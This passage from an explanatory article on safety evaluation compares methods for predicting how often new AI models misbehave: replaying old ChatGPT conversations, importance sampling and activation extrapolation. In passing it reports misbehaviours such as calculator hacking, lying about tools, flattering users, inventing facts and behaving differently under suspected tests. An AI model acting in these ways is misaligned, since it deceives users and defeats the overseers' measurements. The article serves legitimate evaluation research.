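The evaluator can apply this limit without knowing which actions are harmful. If no action becomes more than twice as likely (c = 2), the harm rate can at most double. But c can be very large even when an update adds no action that was strictly impossible before, as in Log C. The limit also applies only to single decisions, and over a task of 20 decisions it becomes c²⁰, which is about a million when c is 2. Removing an action can also add new ones, because an agent that can no longer use one command may try another that the old agent never needed.

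Real updates seem to include both kinds. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and the rates rose in 13 and fell in 7. Nine rates changed by a factor of less than 1.5, and the largest change was by a factor of between five and six. An audit of the new model's conversations found no new type of misbehaviour, although a category as broad as "lying about tools" could contain new kinds of lies.

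### Replaying old conversations

Williams and colleagues use fresh responses from the new model, so they need no importance weights. They take a conversation from an earlier deployment, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and let the new model write the next reply. Their forecast of a misbehaviour's rate after release is the share of these replies that contain it.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026, and had another model grade the replies. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the results. Across three releases and 20 categories, the logarithms of the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91.

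A correlation this high is easy to get, because some misbehaviours are always much more common than others. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the forecasts correlate at about 0.88 with the actual rates, and reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast gives about 0.87. In the researchers' main test, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than the previous model's rates.

Replay predicted large changes in behaviour better than small ones. It predicted the direction of change correctly for 12 of the 13 categories of prohibited content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A conventional test, using prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved, was right for 7 of the 13. For smaller changes, replay was right in 8 of 14 cases and the conventional test in 9, so neither was clearly better than guessing.

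The researchers also found that an automated audit of replayed conversations would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. Reweighting the previous model's replies could not have revealed it if those replies contained no examples. Users had already been asking the kinds of questions that led the new model to misbehave, so the argument about changed agents applies more strongly to a log of old actions than to a log of old contexts.

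The same misbehaviour, calculator hacking, later caused the largest error. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay system and the real one, such as how the tools worked. When they compared replays of old and new conversations within the same system, the largest remaining error was a factor of about 2.5.

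Tool use makes agents harder to evaluate, because one task can involve hundreds of actions that depend on files and services outside the conversation. Running an unreleased agent on the real systems could cause the harm being studied. For about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff, the researchers instead had a language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original task record, the code as it was at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. Another model, asked to tell the real records from the simulated ones, picked the wrong one 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% when the simulator had none of this help. However, the original record is less useful when the new agent's actions differ greatly from those in the record.

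Replay also misses some contexts the new model will face. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show robustness to a sudden change in what a model can do. If the new assistant can make payments, for example, people will ask it to pay bills, but the old conversations contain few such requests. The forecasts also cover one reply at a time, so they miss how a conversation would have developed if the new model had written the replies from the start.

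Earlier turns still carry the old model's style. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) tested this by having models regenerate up to the last nine messages of a conversation and then judge whether the transcript was a test. The identity of the conversation's original model still accounted for 8% to 11% of the variation in these judgements, and this share did not fall steadily as more messages were replaced. This could matter if a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. In Williams and colleagues' own check, GPT-5.2 showed signs of such suspicion at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use, far closer than in conventional tests.

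For tasks that run for hours, OpenAI recommends evaluations that match the mix and length of real tasks. It also built tests from failures it had observed in a long-running model. Such tests can fill a gap in the old logs, but only after someone has seen the failure.

Even perfect replay can still miss rare failures if the sample is too small. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations covered about 700,000 and was designed to detect new misbehaviours that occur in more than about 1 in 35,000 conversations, assuming it would catch any type that occurred at least ten times. At a million conversations a day, a failure at that rate would occur almost 30 times a day.

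### Sampling from a more harmful model

An evaluator who can run the new model doesn't need to wait for rare harms to appear at their natural rate. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to estimate how often a model answers a given request harmfully. It covers five models and 313 undisguised harmful requests from a public benchmark.

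| Model | Requests with a harmful answer when the model always picks the likeliest token | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 random samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A test that collects one answer per request would miss most of these harms, and generating 10,000 answers to every request is expensive. The ideal sampling model would produce only the target's harmful answers, in the same proportions as the target:

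q(a|x) = π(a|x) · h(x, a)/p(x),

where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, and p(x) is the unknown probability of harm. Every sample would then have a weight of exactly p(x), so a single one would give the right answer. Nobody can build this model without already knowing which answers are harmful and how likely they are. Angell and colleagues approximate it with a modified version of the target model that is more prone to harm, and weight its answers back to the target's probabilities.

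They mix some of the target's own probability into the sampling model at every token, so the sampling model can produce anything the target could write. This guarantees shared support but not small weights. If the target contributes a share α at each token, the weight of an answer with T tokens can be as large as α^(−T). Choosing between the two models once per answer would limit every weight to 1/α, as in Hesterberg's design.

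With 1,000 samples per request, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. The researchers report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and say that 500 are enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The method could also estimate how often two of the models flattered users or invented facts, and it helped most where those behaviours were rarest.

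The agreement is more convincing for the less rare harms. When the true probability is 1 in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 ordinary samples contain no harmful answer, and the comparison excluded such cases. The remaining reference estimates therefore average about 1.6 in 10,000, which is too high. Some of the reported probabilities, such as 5 × 10⁻¹², are far too small to check with ordinary sampling.

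### Harms the sampling model rarely produces

Angell and colleagues say the main difficulty is building a sampling model that produces the same harms as the target. Suppose the target gives openly dangerous instructions with probability 0.00002 and subtly wrong medical advice with probability 0.00008, for a total of 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that the sampling model gives the dangerous instructions 30% of the time but the wrong advice with probability 0.000008, a tenth of the target's.

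About 300 of 1,000 samples contain dangerous instructions, and each of these has a tiny weight. The chance that any sample contains the wrong advice is 0.8%. In the remaining 99.2% of cases, the estimate is about 0.00002, a fifth of the true value, with a calculated relative error of only 5%. If one sample contains the wrong advice, its weight of 10 raises the estimate to about 0.01, 100 times the true value. The estimator is unbiased but just as misleading in practice as it was for Log C.

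A more harmful sampling model produces more harmful samples, but its answers may resemble the target's less, which makes the weights more variable. The researchers therefore chose their sampling model's settings by estimating, on a tenth of the requests, which version came closest to the ideal one. For all five models, the chosen version had a lower error than the alternatives they tried. But this method can only account for harms that at least one of the candidate versions produces reasonably often.

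An accurate estimate for one request may also be little help in predicting the outcome of a similar one. When the researchers had another model rewrite each request in 25 ways with almost the same meaning, the probability of harm sometimes changed by several orders of magnitude. In one case it rose from about one in a million to 0.19. This is a serious problem for any method that assumes outcomes change gradually with the meaning of a request.

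An evaluator therefore has to sample many requests and look at how their harm probabilities are distributed. If G(τ) is the share with a probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds τ is

1 − G(τ)ⁿ.

If 1% of requests exceed τ, for example, the chance that at least one of 100 new requests will exceed it is 63%. Angell and colleagues estimated G from a random 30% of their 7,725 rewritten requests and predicted this chance well for the rest. But rewrites of the same request could fall in both parts, so the prediction might not hold for users who ask about other things.

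The method also needs access to the model's internals and a reliable judge of harm, and the researchers tested it only on single replies. For longer conversations, they suggest multiplying the weights across turns and simulating the user, but this would bring back the problems of growing weights and imperfect simulators.

### Estimating a harm without finding an example

Importance sampling fails if the evaluator can't find any examples of the harm. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared it with a method that doesn't need such examples. They used three small language models that always output the most likely next token, and estimated how often random inputs would make a model output a particular token. The true probabilities lay between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They measured these with about 4.3 billion random inputs, but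 allowed each method only about 65,000 runs of the model.

The two importance-sampling methods look for inputs that make the chosen token more likely. One adjusts the probability of each input token separately. The other changes one token at a time in a random walk, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination. The first method did better on the smaller models, and the second did better on the larger ones.

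The alternative, *activation extrapolation*, runs the model on ordinary inputs and fits a distribution to the numbers it computes internally just before the output. The better version splits these numbers into two uncorrelated parts, which it assumes are independent. Pairing every first part with every second part then turns 65,000 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the rare token.

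Both importance-sampling methods were more accurate than extrapolation, which was more accurate than ordinary random sampling. However, the researchers corrected each method's estimates before scoring them, using a curve fitted to the known probabilities of other tokens. An evaluator who faces an unknown harm would not have those probabilities. The tests also covered only single-token outputs and inputs whose tokens were independent, whereas a harmful act by an agent usually involves a long series of connected choices.

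Wu and Hilton still expect extrapolation to be useful where searching is hopeless. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly find an input with a chosen output. Importance sampling would find no examples, but the output's probability is easy to calculate if the output is treated as random. For a harmful behaviour, an evaluator would have to assume that the internal patterns in ordinary data continue into the region where the harm occurs. Without examples of the harm, the evaluator can't test that assumption directly.
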